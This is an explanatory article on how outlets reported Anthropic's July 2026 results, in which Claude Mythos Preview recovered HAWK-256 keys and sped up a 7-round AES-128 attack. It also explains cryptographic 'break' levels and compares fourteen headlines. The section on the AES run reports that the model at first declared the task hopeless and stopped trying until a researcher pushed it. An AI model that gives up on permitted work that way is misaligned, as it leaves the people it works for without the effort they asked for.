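# How the media reported Claude Mythos's July 2026 results on AES and HAWK

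## What are AES and HAWK, and what counts as breaking them?

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the world's most widely used cipher, a method of scrambling data with a secret key so that only holders of the key can read it. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and in July 2026 it was still a candidate in a US government contest. On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, one on HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES. Some outlets reported that AI had cracked encryption, and raised fears for banks and blockchains. Others stressed that the results affected nothing in use. Judging between these accounts takes some background, much of it about the word "break", which cryptographers apply to many results that would never let anyone read a private message.

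### What a cipher does and what a signature does

AES is a block cipher that turns each 128-bit block of data into another block of the same size (a bit is a single 0 or 1). The key determines how the block is scrambled, and anyone with the same key can undo it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for the design in 1997 and chose a cipher called Rijndael in 2000. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) standardized it in three versions, AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256, named for the length of their keys in bits. AES is now very widely used, and *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) lists web browsing, Wi-Fi, 4G and 5G, Bluetooth and the chips in bank cards among its uses.

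A digital signature is a short proof attached to a particular message. The signer produces it with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature is genuine. A signature doesn't hide the message, so an attacker who worked out the secret key could forge signatures but couldn't use the key to read encrypted messages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that when a browser loads a web page, it normally uses a signature to check that it has reached the real site, and a cipher then scrambles the traffic between them.

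HAWK and AES also rest on different mathematics. HAWK relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The secret key is an efficient description of such a grid, and the signer uses it to find a grid point close to a point computed from the message (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024, *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes*). AES has no lattice and no public key. Someone who discovers a hidden regularity in HAWK's grid therefore learns nothing about how well AES scrambles a block, and vice versa. Unlike HAWK, FAEST, another candidate in the same contest, builds its signatures on AES, so a real break of AES would also break FAEST.

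### Measuring work in powers of two

Cryptographers rate an attack by its work factor, the estimated number of steps it needs. They write this number as a power of two because each bit in a key doubles the number of possible values, so a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values. An attacker with no better method has to try them one by one, which is called brute force. If the best known attack on a scheme takes 2^64 steps, the scheme has 64 bits of security.

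Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second. It gets through 2^38 steps in under five minutes. For 2^64 steps it needs about 585 years. The exponents are only 26 apart, but 26 doublings multiply the work by about 67 million. (These are real figures: Anthropic gives them as the cost of recovering a key of HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK meant as a target for researchers, before and after its attack.)

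This notation can mislead in both directions. An attack that runs a thousand times faster than the previous one takes only about ten off the exponent, so it can matter less than it sounds. Nobody can perform 2^118 steps any more than 2^128. "Half the security" is a drastic loss if it means half the bits, though the phrase sounds fairly mild. Going from 64 bits to 32 makes an attack about four billion times faster.

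There is no sharp line between feasible and infeasible computations, but *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2020) offers a useful reference point. At that time, the world's Bitcoin miners together computed a standard function about 2^74 times every ten minutes. At that rate, 2^128 computations would take about 275 billion years. The paper also cites John Kelsey of NIST, who compared the gap between searching 80 bits and 128 bits to the gap between a mission to Mars and one to Alpha Centauri.

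Besides computing steps, many attacks need storage, and many need chosen plaintexts, which are messages that the attacker picks and must get the defender to encrypt under the secret key. An attack can be impractical because it needs too much of any one of these.

### Rounds and the security margin

AES scrambles each block of data in rounds. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shifts the bytes along their rows in a four-by-four grid, mixes the columns and blends in material derived from the key, except that the last round skips the column mixing. AES-128 has 10 rounds, AES-192 has 12 and AES-256 has 14. With few rounds, the relation between input and output stays fairly simple and leaves patterns that an attacker can use, which more rounds hide.

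So researchers who can't make progress against the full cipher attack reduced forms of AES, with five, six or seven rounds, that nobody uses to protect data. This work produces techniques that may one day reach more rounds. It also gives a rough measure of the cipher's strength, called the security margin, which is the number of rounds a cipher has beyond those that the best known attacks can reach. Mouha's review put the margin at three or four rounds for AES, depending on the version. The figures below are for attacks on a single secret key and leave out a family of marginal attacks on the full cipher, discussed later.

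| Version | Rounds | Most rounds attacked by 2021 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| AES-192 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| AES-256 | 14 | 10 | 4 |

"Attacked" here means only that some method would, in theory, take less work than brute force. In 2013, Derbez, Fouque and Jean published the best seven-round attack on AES-128 listed in Mouha's survey. It takes 2^99 steps and 2^97 chosen plaintexts. Aumasson says it needs 2^100 bytes of storage, more than 200 million times the capacity of all the hard drives shipped in 2016, and calls the figures "surrealist".

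Cryptographers disagree about how reassuring a security margin is. In *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* (2000), Schneier told students that most breaks of full ciphers began as attacks on reduced-round versions and grew, sometimes over years. Aumasson sees such attacks mostly as good news for a cipher's designers, because they show that capable people spent a long time on the cipher and broke only some of its rounds. These views led Schneier in 2009 to recommend raising AES-128 to 16 rounds, and Aumasson to recommend cutting it to 9.

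So far the history of AES supports Aumasson. In a talk also called *Too Much Crypto*, he charted the best attacks on five rounds, which took 2^45 steps in 1998 but only 2^16 in 2019. Yet when NIST chose the cipher in 2000, researchers had attacked six or seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, and Mouha found that this still held two decades later. Attacks on a given number of rounds can become much faster without reaching any more rounds. Mouha cautions that cryptographers have no agreed minimum for the margin and that a margin of a single round would be risky, though AES could lose one more round and still have two or three left.

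### NIST's contests and the fall of SIKE

HAWK comes from a later contest than the one that produced AES. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so NIST has been choosing replacements, called post-quantum schemes, since 2016. It selected the first signature schemes in 2022 and asked for more that year, partly because most of the winners relied on similar lattice mathematics and it wanted alternatives in case that mathematics proved insecure.

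In this process, researchers publicly try to break the submitted designs. NIST received 50 submissions by June 2023 and admitted 40 to the first round after checking that each had working code, test results, a written specification and the right legal statements. Alagic and colleagues make clear that NIST did not judge security at that stage, because the rounds were meant to find the weak designs. Fourteen candidates advanced to the second round in October 2024. HAWK was the only one of seven lattice designs to advance. NIST kept it for its strong performance but warned that its security arguments relied on problems less well studied than those behind Falcon, a closely related design that NIST had already selected.

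In December 2025, Liu (2025) wrote to the contest's mailing list on NIST's behalf, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, to encourage more attempts to break the candidates. Such work had helped in earlier rounds to choose schemes and to correct mistakes in the winners. An attack does not always eliminate a candidate. Researchers attacked a scheme called SNOVA twice during the first round, but it is still a candidate because some of its proposed sizes survived. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) named SNOVA and HAWK among the nine schemes advancing in May 2026 to the third round, which NIST expected to last about two years.

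A candidate is a proposal still under evaluation. It isn't a standard, and browsers and banks don't rely on it. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) note that any winner would only add to the signature standards that NIST already has, so a candidate's failure leaves no gap. No one had to replace anything when HAWK's team withdrew it on 29 July 2026.

An earlier attack did far more damage to SIKE, a candidate in NIST's main post-quantum contest. SIKE was a way for two parties to agree on a secret key over an open line, and was based on a method from 2011. It advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022, according to conference slides by Castryck and Decru, the two Belgian researchers who broke it, and their attack was public by the end of that month. The user Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, alerted NIST's mailing list on 30 July and gave the timings: 62 minutes on a single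 processor core for the smallest size proposed for use, and under 21 hours for the largest. David Jao, who co-invented the underlying method, replied within a quarter of an hour that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive". The revised paper by Castryck and Decru, *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, reports shorter times of about ten minutes and a little over three hours.

Computing's *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU* reported that the attack ran on one core of an Intel Xeon E5-2630v2, an ageing server chip. People usually say, as Anthropic's post does, that the candidate was broken in an hour on a laptop. The machine wasn't a laptop, but the description gives a fair idea of how little computing power the attack needed.

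The attack that broke SIKE did not break every related scheme, because it relied on extra information that SIKE's users had to exchange. SQIsign, a signature scheme from the same branch of mathematics, does not reveal that information, and NIST carried it forward in 2026 as one of nine candidates.

### Four things called a break

According to Schneier's course, breaking a cipher in academic cryptography means finding any weakness that an attacker could exploit with less work than brute force. If brute force takes 2^128 encryptions, a method that takes 2^110 is a break, even if it needs an unrealistic amount of data or storage. The words "attack" and "break" therefore cover at least four different levels of achievement.

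1. **A theoretical gain on a weakened version.** The seven-round attack from 2013 belongs here. No one can run it, and if someone could, it would recover keys from a cipher that no one uses. Anthropic's AES result is also on this rung.

2. **A theoretical gain on the full version.** AES has been here for years. In 2011 Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published an attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 that takes about 2^126 steps, which makes it between three and four times faster than brute force. Mouha points out that it is still an exhaustive search, with some of the rounds skipped for each key, and Aumasson thinks its true cost exceeds that of simply trying every key. By the textbook definition AES is a broken cipher. It remains perfectly safe to use.

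3. **A demonstrated key recovery on a small test size.** Here the attack runs, and a real secret key comes out, or an equivalent that works in its place. Designers and sponsors often publish undersized versions of a scheme to invite this. Microsoft had set two such challenges for SIKE, and Castryck and Decru's code solved them in about a minute and a minute and a half. HAWK-256 plays the same part for HAWK. A result of this kind is much easier to check than a theoretical one, because anyone can run the code. What it implies for the full sizes is a separate calculation: SIKE's fell within hours, whereas the full sizes of another scheme may stay far out of reach.

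4. **A practical break of a deployed system.** An attacker defeats a product or service that people already use. Through mathematics alone this is rare. Aumasson could name only a handful of cases for ciphers and related tools, among them Flame, a piece of malware that exploited a weakness in an old function called MD5. SIKE never got this far up, although its break was total, because it was still a proposal.

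When systems in use fail, the cause is more often an implementation flaw, a mistake in the software or hardware that runs an algorithm, than a flaw in the algorithm's mathematical design. Mouha notes that brute force against AES-128 is infeasible for the foreseeable future, but an attacker who can measure small timing differences in a badly written implementation may recover the key in minutes. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let attackers steal secret keys, including AES keys, from servers across the internet without exploiting any weakness in AES. A programmer can fix an implementation flaw with an update, but a design flaw stays in every correct copy of the algorithm until its users change the design or abandon it. This is why even a small mathematical result on AES attracts attention.

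## What did Anthropic publish in July 2026?

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic released a blog post, a technical paper on each of the two attacks, the code behind its experiments and an edited record of the model's reasoning about AES. The post, written for general readers, came from the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests what Anthropic's models can do in areas such as computer security. The papers add qualifications and, in one place, a more serious estimate, so the post alone does not fully describe either attack.

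Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and shared advance copies of the research with the US government and industry partners. On the day of the release, it also announced the HAWK attack on NIST's public mailing list.

### HAWK: a working attack on the test size

HAWK's designers proposed HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 for use and HAWK-256 as a research target. Straznickas and Weis report in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that they recovered working secret keys for HAWK-256. They generated two public keys with the HAWK team's software and attacked both. Every attempt succeeded within a few hours on a single server with 96 processor cores. The Hacker News (2026), a computer security news site, gives the expected running time of the released program as about three hours and 42 minutes. That is equivalent to about 355 hours on one core, compared with about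 one hour for the attack on SIKE's smallest proposed size.

The program produces a key that signs as well as the original secret, a 96-byte seed. This key is longer than the seed, which the program doesn't reconstruct. Finally, the program signs a message with the key and checks the signature with HAWK's reference software. Anyone with a suitable server can verify the result on new keys without following the mathematics. The program accepts HAWK keys of only one size, and Straznickas and Weis write that they have not attempted HAWK-512. They submitted the paper on 3 August to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post new work.

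For the sizes that people might one day have used, then, the damage is a matter of calculation:

| Version | Purpose | Estimated work before | Estimated work after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Research target | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for use | 2^150 gates | At most 2^108 gates |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for use | 2^288 gates | At most 2^182 gates |

The HAWK-256 figure uses a different unit from the figures for the larger sizes. Its 2^38 steps are a rough estimate of the work in one solution of the hard lattice problem at the centre of the attack. The figures for HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 estimate the number of elementary logic operations, called gates, in the whole attack. A step is a much bigger unit than a gate. If the HAWK-256 attack takes 2^38 steps and the server needs three hours and 42 minutes, each core completes only about 215,000 steps a second. Straznickas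 and Weis estimate that solving the HAWK-256 problem once takes 2^52 gates. (They also calculate the earlier figure as 2^62 steps, a little below the 2^64 in Anthropic's post.) The drop from 2^64 to 2^38 therefore can't be compared directly with the drop from 2^150 to 2^108.

Anthropic sums up the result as "effectively cutting its key strength in half". The dimension of the lattice problem roughly halves, from 452 to 257 for HAWK-512 and from 940 to 513 for HAWK-1024. The exponents in the table fall by less, 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024, because the totals allow for the largest number of repetitions the proof permits, which is in the millions. Straznickas and Weis also give an unproven estimate, using the approach HAWK's designers took for their own figures. It is about 2^81 gates for HAWK-512 and 2^147 for HAWK-1024, with exponents close to half the original ones.

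If the lower estimate is right, attacking HAWK-512 would take less than a hundred-millionth of the computation given in the table (2^108). The remaining security margin was perhaps much thinner than 2^108 suggests, although the gate counts leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, which any real attack would have to do.

The post gives none of these numbers for the larger key sizes and adds only that HAWK "remains impractical to attack" with them. Its exact figures, a drop from 2^64 to 2^38, are for HAWK-256. It presents HAWK-256 as one of the "key sizes proposed in the HAWK submission", and that passage leaves out that the designers meant it purely as a target for attacks. Someone who read only the post could easily have mistaken HAWK-256 for a size intended for real use.

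The attack works only on HAWK. Straznickas and Weis explain that it does not carry over to the related design Falcon, and Anthropic adds that it does not affect the other candidates or lattice cryptography in general. The work required for the attack still grows exponentially with key size, so doubling the size of HAWK's keys would restore the lost security. But compact keys were one of HAWK's attractions, and Anthropic acknowledged that doubling their size would remove much of the reason to choose it.

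Anthropic contrasts the 60 hours its model needed with the two years of expert review that HAWK had survived. This is a little unfair to the experts, who had already worked out where a weakness would matter. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown in 2025 that HAWK would be weaker if its lattice had an extra symmetry of a certain kind, though they knew of none that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview found one, and the discovery was new and important. NIST's report on the second round had also asked for more study of the problem on which HAWK's security depends.

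### AES: a faster attack that nobody can run

Nobody has carried out the AES attack, and no existing computer could. It applies to AES-128 reduced from ten rounds to seven, and it speeds up a method that Derbez, Fouque and Jean published in 2013 in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting*. An attacker can run that method with less data by using more storage, or the reverse. The version in Mouha's survey needs 2^97 chosen plaintexts. Nasr and Carlini's *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* starts from a version that needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts but far less storage.

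They reduce the running time from 2^99 steps to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, where a step is the work of one AES encryption. Anthropic's claim that the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best comes from these figures. The range is wide because cryptographers have no standard way to count work that isn't a whole encryption, such as a table lookup. Nasr and Carlini recommend the more cautious 2^91.4 to any reader "who distrusts the finer bookkeeping".

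They also timed the main components of both attacks on a real machine. These measurements imply that the new attack is about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, compared with about 840 times by their count. When they applied their own programming improvements to the old attack, the advantage fell to about 115 times. The new attack was faster on every measure they tried, but "up to 800 times" is the most generous way to state the gain.

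The attack is impractical because it needs too much data. An attacker would have to get the defender to encrypt 2^105 chosen plaintexts of 16 bytes each under a single key. That comes to 2^109 bytes, or about 6.5 × 10^32, which is 512 times the 2^100 bytes that, in Aumasson's comparison, were already far more than the world's hard drives could hold. A machine encrypting a billion blocks a second would need about 1.3 quadrillion years, roughly 90,000 times the age of the universe. Even with all this data, the attack would succeed only about 63% of the time.

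A faster running time does not reduce the amount of data the attack needs. Nasr and Carlini write in the paper that because data remains the bottleneck, "the overall complexity of our attack has not improved". They then describe a second version that needs about 2^96 each of data, time and memory. In the best comparable version of the 2013 attack, the largest of the three was 2^99. By this stricter measure, the new attack is better by a factor of six or seven. The post mentions only the speedup of several hundred times.

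Nobody can run the attack on real seven-round AES-128, so Nasr and Carlini tested it in pieces. To check that the parts fit together, they ran the complete attack on a miniature relative of AES with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all eight keys they tried. (The miniature has fewer than 17 million possible keys, so a computer could simply have tried them all.) On real seven-round AES-128 they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but their test program already had each key and used it to skip the two impossible tasks, gathering the data and building an enormous table. They also produced a computer-checked proof that rules out one kind of hidden flaw in the part of the method that filters out wrong keys. The proof doesn't establish the error rate, which rests on measurements and on an assumption that earlier papers in this line of research also make.

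This is decent evidence, and more than a theoretical attack on a cipher often has, but it is weaker than a recovered key. The HAWK-256 program can be tested directly by checking whether it produces a valid signature.

### What the model did and what the people did

Anthropic estimates that the computing for each discovery would cost roughly $100,000 at the prices it charges for API access to its models. This excludes the researchers' time, which was considerable for AES.

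The HAWK work took about 60 hours, including the model's own checks. Several copies of Mythos Preview worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. Two of them explored the idea that became the attack. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and the two agreed after exchanging messages. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in lattices. According to Anthropic, the operator mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to track ideas and which software to use for checking. Straznickas and Weis describe the human part as mainly "directing, organizing and verifying AI work". They also thank the HAWK team for reviewing the paper and helping them credit earlier research, which they found harder to do properly with AI-assisted work.

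The AES attack took about a week. A researcher built a system that let the model propose ideas and test them by experiment, but in the first runs the model reported that there was nothing to find. In one message, it called AES "the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher wrote back that the models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". The model then rewrote its own working setup to look for new ideas and made some progress on six rounds of AES, after which the researcher suggested trying seven.

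Over the next three days the researcher sent three more substantive messages, which Anthropic reproduces with their spelling mistakes. In two, the researcher told the model to stop looking for easy findings, and in the other refused to let it switch to a different cipher. The central idea came after about three days, and a few more days of work turned it into the attack in the paper. By then the model had produced about a billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

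The reasoning record covers only the run in which that idea appeared. Anthropic's *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026) opens with a note saying that the text is a rewrite. Mythos Preview edited the original for clarity, keeping every action but summarizing the programs it ran and their output, and no human edited anything except the note. The record is less useful as evidence than a raw log because Mythos Preview prepared the account of its own reasoning.

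The instructions for that run asked for an entirely new family of attacks on six-round AES and ruled out five known families as the main approach, including the one the 2013 attack belongs to. The eventual result was an improvement to that same attack, on seven rounds. Earlier copies of the model had already tried about 200 variations on six rounds without beating the published results. The model also had a reference table of the best known attacks, with a remark that any seven-round attack faster than 2^99 would be notable. The final result met that standard, which the project had set beforehand.

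Nasr and Carlini write that a language model discovered the improvements "completely autonomously". This seems a fair description of the mathematics. It fits the project as a whole less well, because people picked the cipher, moved the target from six rounds to seven and kept the model from giving up. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), an outside technical summary, makes a similar distinction. It says that the model did substantial work inside a system that researchers had built, but did not decide by itself to study AES or to publish anything.

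Checking the AES result took far longer than finding it. According to Anthropic, neither Nasr nor Carlini is an expert in cryptography, and they spent several hundred hours over nearly a month learning enough to validate the model's argument and write it up. The outside specialists who commented on an early draft included Derbez and Jean, two of the three researchers behind the 2013 attack, and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. Nasr and Carlini think they could have finished about ten times faster if software could have verified the attack automatically.

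### Reassurances and warnings in the same post

Anthropic states twice near the top of its post that the results do not affect systems in use. In the fourth sentence of the post's five-sentence opening summary, it writes that the results "do not currently affect any production systems", so a reporter who read only the summary would have had the main point. In the introduction, just after describing the two results, Anthropic writes that "no production software will have to change as a result", because HAWK is only a candidate and the AES attack "does not break the full cipher". Further down, it calls the AES attack "completely impractical".

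But the introduction could also support a more frightening story. Anthropic begins by recalling that Mythos Preview had found security holes in almost every piece of software it was tried on, including several widely used collections of encryption code. Those were implementation flaws, but Anthropic says the model can now find "mathematical flaws in the algorithms themselves". In the next paragraph, Anthropic explains that email and online banking depend on such algorithms and warns that flaws in widely used ones "could put billions of users' data at risk".

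That warning is conditional. It concerns widely used systems, which HAWK was not, and contains no claim that anyone has found such a flaw. But it appears before any details of the two results, and three paragraphs before the assurance that no software needs to change, so someone quoting it out of context could easily present it as a description of what Anthropic had discovered.

Other phrases could also mislead readers. Anthropic writes that Mythos found a way to "break" a weaker version of AES. Cryptographers often use the word this way, but it suggests a first success. Researchers had attacked this seven-round version long before, and the new work makes an existing attack faster. To show that late failures are normal in NIST's contests, the section on HAWK mentions that SIKE fell "in an hour on a laptop", but this puts a vivid example of total collapse next to the much milder result against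 HAWK.

In its conclusions, Anthropic calls both attacks "expected results", because NIST's contest exists to expose weak candidates and the AES attack builds on a long line of similar work. But it also writes that in one year language models have gone from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that years of expert review had missed. It adds that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may contain important weaknesses that models will soon be able to find.

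Anthropic supported this with attacks on two more ciphers. The model developed an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, that recovers a key in under an hour on a desktop computer. The best earlier method needed about 2^86 steps. The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent. Both attacks fall far short of breaking the full ciphers, and Anthropic had not yet published the details. On 20 July, according to The Hacker News, researchers from Anthropic and several universities had released CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems for tracking how well models do cryptanalysis.

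The forecast about other ciphers goes well beyond what the two papers establish. AES has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher, and the model made an attack on it faster but did not reach an eighth round. HAWK was new and relied on less-studied problems. The results fit Anthropic's suggestion that neglected designs are the main concern, but they don't show how many such designs are in use or how badly they might fail.

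Near the end, Anthropic asks how researchers should respond if a model finds a weakness "where attacks do have an immediate real-world impact", and it mentions its consultations with the US government. In the same paragraph, it describes the two published attacks as "the strongest attacks we have found to date", which addresses the question of whether it was already holding back something worse.

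## Which headlines said that encryption had been cracked, and what did the articles say?

Anthropic stated the limits of its two results in the summary at the top of its post. Most reporters repeated those limits, but usually below the headline, and some headlines were false. The fourteen headlines compared below come mostly from a search for alarming wording in general and technology outlets, so they can show which kinds of mistake happened but not how common each was. They are in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Turkish, and headlines in other languages may have been more exaggerated.

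The AES result was a theoretical gain on a weakened version of the cipher, the mildest of the four things that people call a break. The HAWK attack recovered working keys for a test size. A headline saying that widely used encryption was cracked is therefore wrong, because "cracked" fits only part of the HAWK result and "widely used" fits only AES.

### Headlines with "cracks", "hacked" or "breaking"

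The most plainly false headline in a news outlet appeared in Germany on 29 July, above FinanzNachrichten.de's *Claude Mythos* (2026). In English it reads "Claude Mythos: Anthropic AI cracks encryption standard – what that means". Most readers would take this to mean that AES itself had been broken. The article's summary says only that the model had reportedly found weaknesses in a weakened version of AES, and that there was no acute danger. The summary also uses *soll*, a German verb for reporting someone else's claim, whereas the headline states the crack as a fact. FinanzNachrichten.de is a stock-market site that advertises more than 12,000 news items every trading day, so many of its visitors probably saw the headline in a list and never read the summary.

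The most dramatic of the fourteen headlines appeared on the Russian security site SecurityLab.ru on 30 July. Antipov (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview отказался работать по скрипту*, announced that the model had "refused to work from the script and accidentally hacked a modern encryption system". The headline is wrong about the target. Antipov writes in the first sentence of the article that the model had found a new attack on a simplified version of a common algorithm, and in the second that there is no direct threat to banks and secure communications.

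The headline is also wrong to say "accidentally", which suggests that the model slipped out of control. Anthropic's researcher had set the model to attack AES and had to keep pushing it, because it reported that the task was hopeless. Antipov describes this correctly further down, and nothing in the article supports the headline's wording.

The headline *AI model cracks encryption schemes*, from the English edition of the German IT site it-daily.net, is harder to judge because the attack did crack HAWK-256, recovering usable secret keys. But HAWK is a signature scheme and doesn't encrypt anything, and nobody cracked AES, which does. The headline is therefore false for both schemes. The article itself is one of the more precise in the set. Its second paragraph introduces HAWK-256 as a challenge size, its fifth gives the reduction from ten rounds to seven, and its sixth ends with the fact that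 neither result affects full AES-128. Together, these paragraphs explain more about the limits of the results than Anthropic's own summary does.

The newsletter post *Notes on Mythos breaking AES* is the only one whose title describes AES as broken. Its writer, mkagenius, mentions the seven rounds in the first sentence, then explains the method to readers who already know some of the jargon. Those readers were unlikely to panic, but the title would better suit the marginal attack of 2011, which covers all ten rounds.

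*Claude AI Finds New Weaknesses in Post-Quantum Cryptography and AES*, an article on the security blog The CyberSec Guru, refers to headlines claiming that AI had cracked AES. None of the news headlines in this set is that explicit, though such headlines may well exist. The German "cracks encryption standard" comes closest.

The web address of the article in The Hacker News contains a similar phrase, "claude ai just cracked post quantum". Post-quantum cryptography is a whole field with several standards already chosen, and the attack works on one candidate. The article itself is careful. Its first sentence specifies HAWK-256 and seven-round AES-128, its third paragraph reports that no production system is affected, and later it warns that "the practical result is narrower than the names HAWK and AES might imply". But when someone pastes the link into a chat or forum, others often see the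 address before they open the article.

### Headlines that left out the limits

Other outlets avoided "cracked" but misled readers by omission, though it isn't always clear whether a headline is incomplete or false. The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms that secure the internet*. The last four words make it false, because neither HAWK nor seven-round AES was used to secure the internet. The headline also attributes the claim to Anthropic, which had written that its findings affected no production system. The Decoder corrects this in the first key point above the article, which mentions both the reduced version of AES and the lack of any immediate impact.

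In Turkey, Tamindir published *Gelişmiş Şifreleme Sistemleri İçin Tehlike Çanları Çalıyor* (2026), which means "Alarm bells are ringing for advanced encryption systems". Turkish readers could connect this headline with AES more easily than the translation suggests, because the cipher's full Turkish name in the article also begins with *gelişmiş şifreleme*. The subheading specifies a simplified version of AES, and a list of key points adds that AI cannot yet break current encryption standards. The headline applies the alarm to full-strength systems, although the attack was on a weaker one. It's still hard to call the headline false, since whether to be alarmed is a matter of opinion.

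The Spanish-language edition of Gizmodo seems to have dropped a disclaimer from its headline. Parolari (2026), in *Claude se encerró una semana con uno de los cifrados más estudiados*, described how Claude had shut itself away for a week with one of the world's most studied ciphers and found a crack that nobody had seen. The second sentence of the headline adds that this changes forever who can look for the internet's next flaws. The article's web address and the picture's description have a different second sentence, beginning "no ha roto internet" (it has not broken the internet), which is most likely from an earlier draft of the headline. Neither the published headline nor the subheading includes this reassurance. The subheading also counts both targets among the most studied cryptographic systems in the world, which is true of AES but not of HAWK.

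*The New York Times* published its story on 28 July under the headline "Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms". As quoted in *Anthropic AI Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, the story refers to a "weakened version of a digital encryption standard that is in pervasive use". The quoted passage then states that the flaws don't concern any standard now in use and that banking and communication systems face no immediate danger. Without that statement, a hurried reader could think that the weakened version is the one in pervasive use.

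SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) and Live Science's *AI found a weakness* have similar headlines. SC Media specifies the seven rounds in its first sentence. Live Science calls AES one of the world's most studied encryption systems, asks whether readers' data is under threat, and answers no in the line below the headline.

*Claude Mythos Preview uncovers flaws in cryptographic security* (Shah, 2026), published by ARY News in Pakistan, has a fairly mild headline but takes longer than any of the other articles to reach the limits of the AES result. It opens with weaknesses that researchers had overlooked for years, and the second paragraph explains that cryptography protects web traffic, emails and banking details. The fourth paragraph says that HAWK is a prototype. The first half of the article doesn't mention AES, and the seventh paragraph explains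 that the other paper concerns shortened versions of it. Only the tenth of the eleven paragraphs says plainly that existing standards and personal data are not suddenly insecure.

Anthropic's own title was equally incomplete. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* doesn't mention the reduced rounds or HAWK's status, and neither does the one-line description that the company attached to the page for link previews. An editor could have copied either one exactly and produced a headline much like SC Media's.

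### Headline and article side by side

Two of the fourteen headlines are accurate enough to be understood without their articles. Claessens (2026), in *Avec deux découvertes majeures, Claude fait tomber un candidat à la cryptographie*, reported for the French technology site Clubic that Claude had brought down a post-quantum candidate and was pushing research on AES to its limits. The first claim is accurate, because HAWK's team had withdrawn the scheme the day before, but the second is slightly exaggerated. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours* describes the HAWK-256 result well enough, since that size existed as a test.

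The table shows how serious a break each headline suggests on its own, and where someone who reads further would first find a limit on that claim.

| Outlet, country or language, date in 2026 | Headline, in English | What it suggests | First limit | Headline on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanzNachrichten.de, Germany, 29 July | Anthropic AI cracks encryption standard | Practical break of AES | Summary | False |
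| Antipov, SecurityLab.ru, Russia, 30 July | Model "accidentally hacked a modern encryption system" | Practical break of a system in use | First sentence | False |
| it-daily.net, Germany, undated | AI model cracks encryption schemes | Practical break of systems in use | Second paragraph for HAWK, fifth for AES | False |
| mkagenius, newsletter in English, undated | Notes on Mythos breaking AES | Break of full AES | First sentence | False |
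| The Decoder, in English, undated | Mythos found vulnerabilities in algorithms "that secure the internet" | Weakness in systems in use | First key point | False |
| Tamindir, Turkey, 29 July | Alarm bells are ringing for advanced encryption systems | Threat to systems in use | Subheading | Incomplete |
| Parolari, Gizmodo en Español, in Spanish, 29 July | Claude found an unseen crack in a much-studied cipher | Weakness in full AES | Not in headline or subheading | Incomplete |
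| *The New York Times*, quoted by Slashdot, US, 28 July | Model finds flaws in tough-to-crack encryption algorithms | Weakness in full algorithms | First quoted sentence | Incomplete |
| SC Media, US, 29 July | AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES | Weakness in full AES | First sentence | Incomplete |
| Live Science, in English, undated | AI found a weakness in a much-studied encryption system | Weakness in full AES, perhaps a threat to users | Line below headline | Incomplete |
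| The CyberSec Guru, in English, undated | Claude finds new weaknesses in post-quantum cryptography and AES | Weakness in full AES | Line below headline | Incomplete |
| Shah, ARY News, Pakistan, 30 July | Mythos uncovers mathematical flaws in cryptographic security | Weakness in unnamed systems | Fourth paragraph for HAWK, seventh for AES | Incomplete |
| Claessens, Clubic, France, 30 July | Claude brings down a post-quantum candidate and pushes AES research | Failure of a candidate | Headline ("candidate") | Fair |
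| TweakTown, in English, undated | Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test | Key recovery on a test size | Headline ("test") | Fair |

Five headlines are false as an ordinary reader would understand them, but each article corrects its headline, usually within a sentence or two. Another seven headlines are incomplete, though defensible if the reader already knows that the AES in question has seven rounds. One article, TweakTown's, is wrong about what the model attacked, although its headline is one of the two fair ones.

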